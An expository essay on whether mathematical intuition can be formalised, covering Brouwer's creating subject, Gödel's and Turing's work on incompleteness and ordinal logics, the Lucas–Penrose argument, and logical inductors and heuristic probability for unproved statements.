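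From the late 1920s Brouwer used choice sequences that depend on when an idealised mathematician, the "creating subject", proves something. The creating subject never makes mistakes, never forgets and always has time for another step. In one such sequence, it chooses 0 repeatedly as long as it has neither proved nor refuted Goldbach's conjecture. If it proves the conjecture just before the mth choice, it chooses 1/2ᵐ from then on, and if it refutes the conjecture at that point, it chooses −1/2ᵐ from then on. The sequence converges to a number s. Brouwer argued that s is not 0, but anyone who could show that s is positive or that it is negative would have settled Goldbach's conjecture.

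Heyting and others doubted that an argument about what somebody has proved so far belongs in mathematics. In 1967 Kreisel proposed axioms that would make its assumptions explicit, and Anne Troelstra refined them in 1969. In a later notation, □ₙA means that by stage n the subject has made A evident. The axioms are:

- **Decidability:** at each stage n, either □ₙA or not □ₙA.
- **Memory:** if □ₙA, then □ₘA at every later stage m.
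- **Correctness:** if □ₙA at some stage n, then A.
- **No hidden truths:** if A, then it is impossible that the subject never makes A evident.

These axioms imply that s is not 0. If s were 0, the subject would never prove or refute A, so by the last axiom both A and "not A" would be false, which is a contradiction.

A stronger version of the last axiom states that if A, then □ₙA at some stage n. This would be absurdly optimistic if there were truths the subject had yet to discover, but Van Atten defends the axiom by pointing out that for Brouwer there are none. A is true only once the subject has constructed a proof of it, which it did at some particular moment.

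Saul Kripke had meanwhile found a way to leave out the subject. In a letter to Kreisel in about 1965, he proposed what is called Kripke's schema: for every statement A there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that consists entirely of 0s exactly when A is false, and that contains a 1 only if A is true. The schema follows from Kreisel's axioms, since the subject can write 1 in the nth place if □ₙA and 0 otherwise. The logician John Myhill preferred the schema for technical work because it mentions only the values of a sequence, but he thought that the axioms gave the deeper analysis. Van Atten sees no way to justify the schema except through the subject.

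With the stronger axiom, the subject can compute a function that no Turing machine can. Let f(n, m) be 1 if by stage m the subject has proved that the nth Turing machine never stops, and 0 otherwise. The subject can find any value by waiting until stage m and checking what it has proved. By the axioms, the nth machine never stops if and only if f(n, m) is 1 for some m. If a Turing machine could compute f, it could decide whether any given machine stops by running that machine while searching for such an m. Turing proved that no machine can do this. This doesn't contradict the Church–Turing thesis, because the values of f depend on which proofs the subject finds and when, not on a fixed rule. A short list of axioms can therefore describe a mind that no machine could imitate.

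### Troelstra's paradox

Troelstra noticed in 1969 that the subject's knowledge of its own work can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that the subject draws exactly one conclusion at each stage. Some of these conclusions have the form "a is a lawlike sequence", meaning that a definite recipe fixes its terms, and Troelstra allowed recipes that refer to the subject's own stages. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be these sequences in the order in which the subject reaches them, and let c be the sequence whose xth term is the xth term of aₓ plus 1. This is a definite recipe, so the subject can conclude that c is lawlike, and c must be somewhere in the list, say as a₇. But then the seventh term of c is one more than itself.

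Troelstra proposed sorting sequences into levels, so that c belongs to a higher level than the sequences in its definition. Joop Niekus instead lets the subject refer only to future stages. Van Atten rejects both solutions and questions whether the list exists. The xth term of c requires a stage at which the subject reaches its xth lawlike sequence, but the subject can put this off for as long as it likes. We have no stage by which it must get there, although it can never be settled that it won't. To infer such a stage, we would need Markov's principle, that a search which can't fail forever must succeed, and van Atten denies that this holds for freely chosen activity.

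The paradox uses assumptions that go beyond the listed axioms, such as that the subject draws one conclusion at each stage. Dirk van Dalen showed in 1982 that adding the theory of the subject to intuitionistic arithmetic yields no new theorems of arithmetic. Krivtsov later thought that this proof needed replacing and gave a new proof of a more limited result. Kreisel took van Dalen's theorem as further evidence that the theory was mathematically sterile. Van Atten disagrees and lists several later applications, most of which use the strong form of Kripke's schema.

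### Choice sequences in proof assistants

Ordinary type theory has no natural way to represent objects that are still being constructed. In 2018 Mark Bickford, Liron Cohen, Robert Constable and Vincent Rahli extended the type theory of Nuprl, a proof assistant in Martin-Löf's tradition, to include choice sequences. Their system stores each choice in its library when it is made, so later reasoning must be consistent with it. They used Coq to check a model of the system and several axioms that logicians had proposed for such sequences.

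Other machine-checked work has examined how Brouwer's principles relate to rival ones. His fan theorem concerns trees with finitely many branches at each point. If every infinite path through such a tree eventually meets a marked point, then there is a single depth by which all of them have done so. The theorem fails if we assume that every sequence is computable by some Turing machine, because in some trees every computable path meets a marked point but no single depth is enough for all of them. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020) surveys this assumption and its relation to many other axioms, with every result checked in Coq. Coq's theory alone proves neither excluded middle nor strong axioms of choice, so a user can add axioms that agree with Brouwer's principles or axioms that contradict them, and Coq will check the proofs either way.

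### The record and the activity

Formal systems have captured more of Brouwer's view than his remarks on language would suggest. Heyting formalised its logic, Kreisel and Troelstra wrote axioms for a mind working through time, and a proof assistant can store free choices. Brouwer could reply that these are only traces of the mental activity. Van Atten notes that in Martin-Löf's theory truth has no tense, and that first-person knowledge plays a part but isn't in the content of the mathematics. The axioms for the creating subject include both time and a knower, but they don't determine what the subject will prove next. Nobody could therefore continue the subject's work from Kreisel's axioms in the way a stranger could finish a sum from a note left by Turing's person.

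The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference. Until the Lean proof of November 2026, it was a standard example of a statement for which nobody could assert excluded middle. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the AI system Claude. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The hypothesis is now a theorem by the usual standard, but Brouwer wrote that experiences we expect, or attribute to others, are true "only as anticipations and hypotheses". On his account, the Lean file is a set of instructions that no mind has followed. An intuitionist would also have to ask whether it relies on excluded middle. De Toffoli and Duede,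 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly argue that a proof must be intelligible to people, but they also require that people can share it, which matters much less on Brouwer's view.

A weakness of this reply is that, if every written system is only a trace, no success in formalising mathematics could count against Brouwer and no failure could support him. He also has to explain how he can state a philosophy in words and expect others to accept it. Van Atten (2002), in *The irreflexivity of Brouwer's philosophy*, argues that his general philosophy can't account for itself, and so can't justify the mathematics he built on it. Inner evidence is also less secure than Brouwer suggests. Heyting admitted that it isn't "intuitively clear what is intuitively clear in mathematics", and ranked statements by how evident they are. He put 2 + 2 = 4 at the top and 1002 + 2 = 1004 lower,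 because we get the second from a general rule and not by counting. He placed choice sequences among the notions that make a statement less evident.

Brouwer is right that writing down a construction is different from carrying it out, but the same is true of adding 1 to 299, which Turing formalised successfully. The difference matters only if carrying out a construction involves something that affects which mathematics people can do and that no written system could include. Venkatesh suggests that finding out is a question for psychology, because a formal language that truly followed mathematical thinking would in effect be a model of part of the brain. In 1912 Brouwer had accused his opponents of leaving psychologists to choose the "truly mathematical" language.

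Heyting's warning about finitely many rules is easier to test against evidence than the claim about inner acts. So far, his own logic has covered all the logic that intuitionists use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that intuitionists can't rule out discovering another logical principle that they would find evident but that doesn't follow from his axioms.

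## Whether one formal system can hold everything people find evident

Heyting's finite list of rules has so far been enough for the logic that intuitionists use, but mathematicians also need axioms about particular things, such as the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no formal system can prove all the truths about whole numbers without also proving falsehoods. Many people have concluded that no fixed system can include everything we find obvious, because given any list of axioms, we can see that a further one is true. Gödel believed this too, but he knew that his theorems did not prove it.

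### A true sentence that the system cannot prove

The standard formal system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms include the formula for addition that gave 7 + 5 = 12 in the first section, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Gödel's theorems apply to PA and to any stronger system S that is consistent, meaning that S never proves both a statement and its negation.

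Gödel first found a way to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. If we give the symbol "0" the number 1 and the symbol "=" the number 2, we can code the formula 0 = 0 as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Because every whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, we can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so we can code it as a number too. "The number n codes a proof in S of the formula with code m" is then a statement about two numbers, which we can check by calculating.

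The logician Solomon Feferman explains the first incompleteness theorem in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. Gödel constructed a sentence G that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves equivalent to the statement that the formal system S does not prove G. If S proved G, some number would code the proof, and S could confirm this by calculation. S would then also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to that statement.

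PA can prove every step of that argument, so it proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G, which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. Tarski's axioms for elementary geometry are complete. The incompleteness theorems don't apply to that system because it can't express enough about whole numbers.

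Consistency is also weaker than truth. Since PA doesn't prove that PA is consistent, we can add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" without causing a contradiction. The result is a consistent system with a false axiom, and nobody would find that axiom evident.

### The case that obviousness outruns every system

A mathematician who finds the axioms of PA evident also has good reason to accept that PA is consistent. The axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so PA never proves 0 = 1. *Truth and Turing* asks who would work in PA if they believed it was inconsistent. But PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so it doesn't capture everything the mathematician finds evident.

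Adding the missing axiom produces a larger system that can't prove its own consistency either. Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that one can also move to a richer system. The natural axioms for sets of whole numbers prove that PA is consistent, and the natural axioms for sets of those sets prove that this richer system is consistent. Each system proves the consistency of the one before it but not its own.

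In a lecture draft from the late 1930s, which Sieg quotes, Gödel concluded that no formal system can capture everything mathematicians find evident, even about whole numbers. In a 1939 logic course at Notre Dame, he imagined a machine with a crank that, as someone kept turning it, would eventually write down every truth of first-order logic. But no machine can decide whether any given formula is such a truth, and he took this to mean that machines will never replace the human mind, even for that question.

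By 1951 Gödel was more careful. He argued that nobody can consistently claim to see with mathematical certainty that a particular system's axioms are correct and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something that doesn't follow from them. This rules out a system that people recognise as both correct and complete. A system might still contain everything that people could ever prove, as long as nobody could prove that the system is correct.

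### Gödel's two alternatives

In that 1951 lecture, given to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, which is everything that is true, from subjective mathematics, which is everything the human mind can prove. Subjective mathematics isn't limited to what people have proved so far or will ever get round to proving. It covers whatever idealised mathematicians could prove in principle, starting from axioms they find evident. Gödel then argued roughly as follows:

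1. Suppose that a machine could list every axiom that people find evident, and that people draw conclusions from these axioms by mechanical rules. A machine could then list all of subjective mathematics, which would be the set of theorems of some formal system F.
2. Assume that whatever people can prove in this idealised sense is true. Then F is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F doesn't prove "F is consistent".
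4. F doesn't prove "F is inconsistent" either, because that is false.
5. People can prove exactly what F proves. They could therefore never prove or refute "F is consistent", whatever methods they used.

So either no machine can list all the axioms that people find evident, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a person could conceive would settle them. Both may be true. The unsolvable problem would have a simple form, like Goldbach's conjecture, because "F is consistent" means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. Logicians later showed that every problem of this form is equivalent to asking whether some equation has no whole-number solutions.

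Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Sieg points out that establishing it requires Turing's analysis of calculation, because step 1 moves from a finite rule to a machine. It also requires that people's methods of inference, as well as their axioms, follow a mechanical rule.

Gödel added that if a machine did list subjective mathematics, people would keep finding new evident axioms without being able to understand the rule that produced them, and would wrongly take this as proof that the mind is inexhaustible. So the experience of always being able to add another axiom, though it is the most natural evidence against such a machine, doesn't show whether one is possible.

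Gödel nevertheless thought that the human mind surpasses every machine. He shared Hilbert's optimistic but unproved conviction that people can solve every mathematical problem. If no problem is absolutely unsolvable, the disjunction implies that no machine lists the evident axioms. Sieg notes that Gödel also had to assume that the brain is a finite machine, and that every finite machine is equivalent to a Turing machine, to conclude that the mind is more than the brain. Gödel's best evidence that the mind keeps going beyond any fixed set of rules was the search for new axioms about infinite sets, which he also cited in his 1972 objection to Turing.

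### Turing's marked steps

In his 1938 dissertation, Turing had accepted that no formal system eliminates intuition, and tried instead to confine it to a single kind of step. He wrote that before Gödel's theorems, some people had hoped to replace all intuitive judgements with a finite number of rules. Turing aimed to "eliminate intuition, and leave only ingenuity" as far as possible, and did not mind how much ingenuity a proof would then require. A machine can list all the theorems of a formal system, so someone who wants a proof can wait for it to appear instead of using ingenuity to find it.

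He wanted a system in which it is always clear whether a step relies on intuition or is purely mechanical. It should strain intuition as little as possible, and if the intuitive steps are correct, it must be beyond reasonable doubt that the results are correct too.

He added consistency statements repeatedly and numbered the stages with ordinals, which continue beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Stage 0 is PA. Stage 1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, stage 2 adds the axiom that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent.

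Stage ω is hard to define exactly. A statement that a system is consistent has to describe the system's axioms, and stage ω has infinitely many new ones, so the description must be a program that produces them. Turing therefore attached systems to notations for ordinals instead of to the ordinals themselves. In modern versions, a notation for ω is a program that outputs notations for a rising sequence of ordinals whose limit is ω, such as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many different programs do this. No mechanical test can determine, for every program, whether it will keep producing proper notations forever, so somebody has to see that it will. Recognising a notation was the only kind of intuitive step Turing allowed.

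### Proving Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines

Turing proved a completeness theorem for this method. If a statement of the form "every whole number has property P" is true, and anyone can check by calculation whether a given number has P, then the system at some notation for ω + 1 proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so if it is true, some system at stage ω + 1 proves it.

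The result relies on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a version that doesn't need ordinals. In this version, a list of axioms, L, contains the axioms of PA and, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, also contains 0 = 1. A machine can produce L by writing out the axioms of PA while it tests even numbers, and adding 0 = 1 if it finds a counterexample.

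Suppose that L is consistent. Then it doesn't contain 0 = 1, so Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample and is true. We can carry out this argument in PA, so if we add the axiom "L is consistent" to PA, we can prove the conjecture in a few lines. If the conjecture is true, L has the same axioms as PA, so the new axiom seems to mean only that PA is consistent. But nobody can know that L and PA have the same axioms without knowing that the conjecture is true.

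Turing hid the same trick in the notation. Imagine a program e that, given n, tests the even numbers up to n. If they all pass, e outputs the usual notation for n. If one fails, e outputs a notation for the ordinal that comes immediately after the one e itself denotes. (A program can refer to itself in this way.)

- If Goldbach's conjecture is true, e outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, so e is a notation for ω. The notation for the next ordinal then denotes ω + 1, and its system has the axiom "the system at e is consistent".
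- If the conjecture is false, the system at e contains the system that comes after it, including that same axiom. The system at e then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

The system at ω + 1 can prove that if the conjecture is false, the system at e is inconsistent. Its axioms include the claim that the system at e is consistent, so it can prove the conjecture. The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements at the finite stages. Turing had to go to ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage that allows an odd description of the axioms.

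Turing wrote that "as usual" the theorem "is of no value". He pointed out that anyone who proved Fermat's last theorem this way would be assuming its truth by accepting a certain formula as a notation for an ordinal. A machine can write down the required formula for any statement of this form, true or false, so all the difficulty is in recognising that the formula is a proper notation.

Turing also showed that we can't avoid this by making the theorems depend only on the ordinal and not on how it is written. With almost any reasonable notation, systems with this property can't be complete.

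### All the truths of arithmetic

Turing also hoped to reach more complicated statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that...". An example is the claim that for every number there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. His method can't reach all the true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that the systems in Turing's method prove nothing beyond what follows from PA and the true statements of the simpler, Goldbach-like form.

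Feferman solved the problem in 1962 by adding an axiom at each stage that is stronger than a consistency statement, which rules out only a proof of a contradiction. His axiom, the uniform reflection principle, covers each property A that the language of arithmetic can express. It states that for every number n, if the system proves that n has A, then n does have A. Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic, however complicated, is provable at some notation for an ordinal below a fixed bound.

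This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems, because different truths need different notations. If one notation were enough for all of them, a machine could list them all, as *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains for the simpler statements. Feferman's proof is much harder than Turing's, but it is circular in the same way, because it starts from the truth of the statement and constructs a notation to suit it. Recognising the notation is therefore at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true.

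Feferman also proved that there are endless paths of ever larger notations along which the systems prove every truth of arithmetic. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic. Anyone who could follow the path would already know more than they could learn from it.

People can sometimes recognise an ordinal without already assuming the theorem it is used to prove. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by using induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Someone can come to accept that this ordering supports induction by studying it, without first deciding whether arithmetic is consistent. At the end of his dissertation, Turing proposed a system on this model, in which one may add an axiom for an ordinal notation "whenever we feel certain"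 that it is one. Turing therefore succeeded in marking where intuition enters, but he couldn't keep the marked steps easy while also having the systems prove everything that is true.

### Lucas, Penrose and the sentence we can see to be true

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. Suppose someone proposes a machine as a complete model of the mathematical mind. The machine's output corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a sentence G that it can't prove. But we can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, so we can do something the machine can't. The same goes for any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose made this argument famous in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

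The argument fails because Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. PA already proves that conditional, so a machine can prove it too. To go further than the machine, people would have to know that the system is consistent, and they usually can't tell that by looking at the axioms.

Koellner illustrates this with the system consisting of PA and the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, so if it were false, PA could refute it by calculating with a counterexample, and the system would be inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. When Koellner published the example in 2018, nobody knew whether the system was consistent. Mathematicians could not see it from the axioms and found out only in November 2026 from the Lean proof, which, Williams reports, an independent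 group verified with several proof-checkers a day after its release.

The same reasoning applies to any statement of this form. A mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle all such statements, which no machine can do. Lucas's argument therefore has to assume that people have an ability no machine has, which is what it was meant to prove.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) concludes in *Incompleteness ex machina* that human mathematicians have no more absolute certainty that formal systems are consistent than machines would. If a machine could assert only what it had proved from fixed axioms, people would have an advantage whenever they correctly guessed that a system was consistent. But a machine could guess too, and sometimes be wrong, as people are. For example, Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that the axioms Frege had proposed as laws of logic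 were contradictory.

Lucas replied that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, because thinking would be impossible otherwise and because we can resolve to withdraw a claim whenever we discover a contradiction. He later added that the mechanist, who offers the machine as a model of the mind, must guarantee that it is consistent. But a willingness to correct mistakes doesn't make anyone certain that no contradiction remains. Feferman replies that mechanists can refuse to guarantee consistency. They can rely instead on the possibility, which Gödel raised in 1951 and Kreisel raised again in 1972, that brain science might one day provide strong evidence that people's mathematical thinking corresponds to a particular formal system. That evidence would be empirical, so it wouldn't be a proof that the system is correct and wouldn't violate Gödel's theorem.

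### Axioms for what people could prove

Gödel's argument relies on the idea of what people could prove in principle, which has no agreed definition. The logician William Reinhardt nevertheless studied it exactly in the 1980s, by writing down axioms for it in the way that Kreisel had for Brouwer's creating subject. Koellner's version, which he calls EAT, combines PA and standard axioms for truth with four principles about what people could prove:

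- People could prove every truth of first-order logic.
- If people could prove A and could prove "if A then B", they could prove B.
- Whatever people could prove is true.
- If people could prove A, they could prove that they could prove A.

These principles describe a superhuman mathematician, since most truths of first-order logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner doubts that the idealisation makes sense, but accepts it for the sake of argument because it gives Lucas and Penrose everything they could reasonably ask for. If these assumptions don't refute mechanism, the view that some machine lists exactly what people could prove, then weaker ones won't either.

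Reinhardt showed that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system, which supports Gödel's description of it as mathematically established. He and Timothy Carlson also found out which forms of mechanism are consistent with the axioms:

| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly what people could prove. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| People could prove that some machine does this. | Yes (Carlson, 2000) |
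| There is a particular machine of which people could prove that it does this. | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two rows differ in the way that knowing some ticket will win a raffle differs from knowing which ticket will win. It is consistent with these axioms that people could prove they are equivalent to some machine, but they could never prove which one. Koellner thinks that Lucas and Penrose may have confused the two claims. Their reasoning refutes the claim in the last row, but they concluded that the claim in the first row is false, which Reinhardt's result shows cannot be proved from these axioms.

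The axioms don't prove mechanism either. All four principles hold if people could prove every truth, and mechanism would then be false, because no machine lists every truth. So settling the question would require an assumption about human abilities that goes beyond the axioms.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that mathematicians can't even consistently believe that a mechanical procedure captures their reasoning. Stating the argument requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences that themselves mention truth. Unrestricted principles for such a notion lead to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Gödel had predicted that solving these paradoxes would produce a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, sets out a natural system that has this kind of truth and proves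 Gödel's disjunction. However, *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's argument.

### Axioms that grow with the language

In most of this debate, people compare the mind with a list of theorems. Feferman considers this the wrong comparison, because two systems can produce the same theorems in very different ways, and a mechanist presumably wants to explain how people produce proofs. He also calls it "hubris" to expect mathematics alone to determine what mathematicians can and can't do.

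Feferman observes that a formal system normally fixes its language in advance, whereas mathematicians keep introducing new concepts. In PA, for example, induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that PA's symbols can express. People who accept induction surely don't have that list in mind. They accept it for any property that makes sense, including ones they have yet to encounter. As an alternative, Feferman proposes open-ended systems, with a finite number of general principles that apply automatically to any new vocabulary. He suggests that one such system might constrain all mathematical thinking, now and in future.

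Suppose, for example, that we add the word "true" for sentences of arithmetic, with the obvious rules, such as that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. This is new vocabulary, because Tarski showed that the language of PA can't define it. If induction now applies to it, we can prove that PA is consistent. Every axiom of PA is true, and each rule leads from truths to truths, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA doesn't prove it. The principle of induction hasn't changed, but we can now use it to prove the consistency statement that PA couldn't prove, because we understand one more concept.

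Feferman calls the proposal rather speculative, but it suggests a better account of what a fixed system leaves out. The principles that people find obvious might fit in a short list, while the range of concepts they apply to keeps growing. In that case, the difficulty in formalising intuition in advance would lie mainly in knowing which concepts are meaningful, rather than which principles are obvious, since someone has to recognise that a new concept makes sense before applying the principles to it. Gödel's remark that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them suggests something similar.

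Incompleteness has had little effect on the formalisation of ordinary mathematics. Once someone states an evident principle that a system lacks, others can add it as an axiom or move to a stronger system, and a machine can check proofs that use it. Aaronson wrote in 2018 that, apart from questions about infinite sets, nobody knew whether any major open problem was undecidable in Gödel's sense. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a possible case, and Lean's kernel has since accepted a proof of it. Gödel's theorems rule out a finished list of axioms that people could know to be both correct and sufficient.

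The theorems of Gödel and Turing rule out nothing about how to choose the steps of a proof. Turing set that question aside by assuming unlimited patience, so that every provable theorem turns up eventually. Aaronson makes a similar point about infallibility. An AI system could change the world, he argues, if it were merely as good as people at deciding what to believe, and the theorems don't prevent that.

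## Giving hunches numbers: probability for unproved statements

Mathematicians believe some unproved statements more strongly than others. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) describes them as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, quietly confident of the Riemann hypothesis, and almost certain that P ≠ NP, which means that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. These judgements affect how mathematicians spend their time. For example, someone who wants to show that one statement implies another often looks for an intermediate statement, and has to guess which candidates are true before trying to prove any of them.

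The obvious way to formalise such hunches is to treat them as probabilities.

### Pólya's patterns

George Pólya began this work in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), where he collected patterns by which evidence short of proof supports a conjecture. The philosopher David Corfield notes on the online wiki nLab that Pólya wanted to know how much belief the evidence justifies, not what persuades people.

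In Pólya's basic pattern, a conjecture A implies something we can check, B. If B turns out false, A is false, but if B turns out true, A becomes more credible, especially if B was otherwise unlikely. For example, Euler's formula for solids with flat faces and no dents states that the number of faces plus the number of corners equals the number of edges plus 2. Someone might guess this from a cube, which has 6 faces, 8 corners and 12 edges. By the formula, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners should have 30 edges, and it does. This supports the guess more than another box would, because a wrong formula that happened to fit cubes would probably fit other boxes too.

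Gowers follows Corfield in treating Pólya's rules as a form of Bayesian reasoning. By Bayes' theorem, if A implies B, the probability of A after we learn B is the old probability of A divided by the old probability of B. Suppose we gave A a probability of 50%. Learning B raises that to 53% if we were already 95% sure of B, but to 83% if we were only 60% sure. In 2012 the number theorist Peter Sarnak offered evidence of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis, noting that mathematicians had derived many consequences from it and later proved a significant number of them without using it. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, also takes a Bayesian view of the evidence for and against the hypothesis.

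### Why every theorem gets probability 1

Bayes' theorem belongs to ordinary probability theory, which doesn't allow uncertainty about theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Whatever a statement implies must be at least as probable as the statement itself, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit before doing any calculation. Every theorem therefore gets probability 1, and every refutable statement gets probability 0. The theory describes someone who already knows all the consequences of their beliefs and never needs to look for a proof.

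The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a reasoner need not respect an implication until somebody has proved it. His suggestion leaves open which probabilities are reasonable before then, when people often suspect that two statements are related but can't prove it.

The logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities of sentences in 1964. Theorems must get 1 and refutable sentences 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them holds must be the sum of their probabilities. For a person with limited time, coherence is best seen as something to approach, and Gaifman turned to reasoners with limited resources in a 2004 paper. He also proposed that someone who checks more and more cases of a general claim, and finds that they all hold, should approach certainty that it is true. Garrabrant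 and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy this rule and also become coherent in the limit, so they gave up the rule and kept coherence as the goal.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market that sells shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Each day the market publishes new prices, while a slow process lists theorems. For example, by day n the process might have listed every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

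The traders are computer programs that see the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. A trader's daily computing time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each one. Its total gain grows without limit, though it risked only what it spent before the theorem was listed.

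A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem, though neither A nor B is, and the market sells A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are together worth at least $10, since at least one of the two sentences is true. A trader's net worth is therefore calculated under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is compatible with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

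The definition also requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, they would want to trade at every price, and the market could not settle. Continuity means that a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, so the market can settle there.

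Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. It works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each one limited budgets, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to later ones. On day n it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1 forever. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large one could too, so none can.

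### What the market learns, and how slowly

Many good properties follow from this one criterion. Each price eventually settles, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices satisfy Gaifman's conditions for coherence.

Prices can also be right long before there is a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the program takes much longer to run on each new input. We can prove that the output for a particular input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but that might take centuries. For large enough n, a logical inductor will price the statement about input n close to $1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying cheap shares and waiting for the program to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to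 trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

When no efficient program can find a pattern in which statements are true, the prices match how often such statements are true. If late digits of π are hard to predict, then before anyone calculates them, the price of a contract that pays $1 if a digit is 7 approaches 10 cents for later and later digits. This makes precise the idea that a hunch can be reasonable even though the answer is already fixed.

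Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. It doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, and it uses its resources very inefficiently. Its guarantees also hold only eventually, and no one can calculate how long that takes. Suppose we could compute a day after which the price of any theorem must stay above 99 cents, and do the same for 99.9 cents and so on. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would be too low after one of these deadlines. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for such a price. One of the two would always turn up, but no mechanical test for provability exists, so we can't compute these deadlines.

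The market is also limited as a model of mathematicians, who change their minds when they hear a good argument. A logical inductor wouldn't raise its price for a conjecture just because somebody produced a convincing argument short of a proof. It would first have to learn from experience that arguments of that type tend to be right.

### Counting twin primes without a proof

Such reasons are often heuristic arguments, which are non-rigorous arguments that a statement is likely to be true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) shows how these arguments work using the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

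The prime number theorem implies that about 1 in ln x of the numbers near x are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about 1 in 14. We don't know how to calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but we can estimate it by treating the two events as independent and multiplying their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln x)². Christiano and colleagues use the term "presumption of independence" for the rule that we multiply the probabilities unless there is a known reason not to. Tao had stated the same principle in a 2012 blog post.

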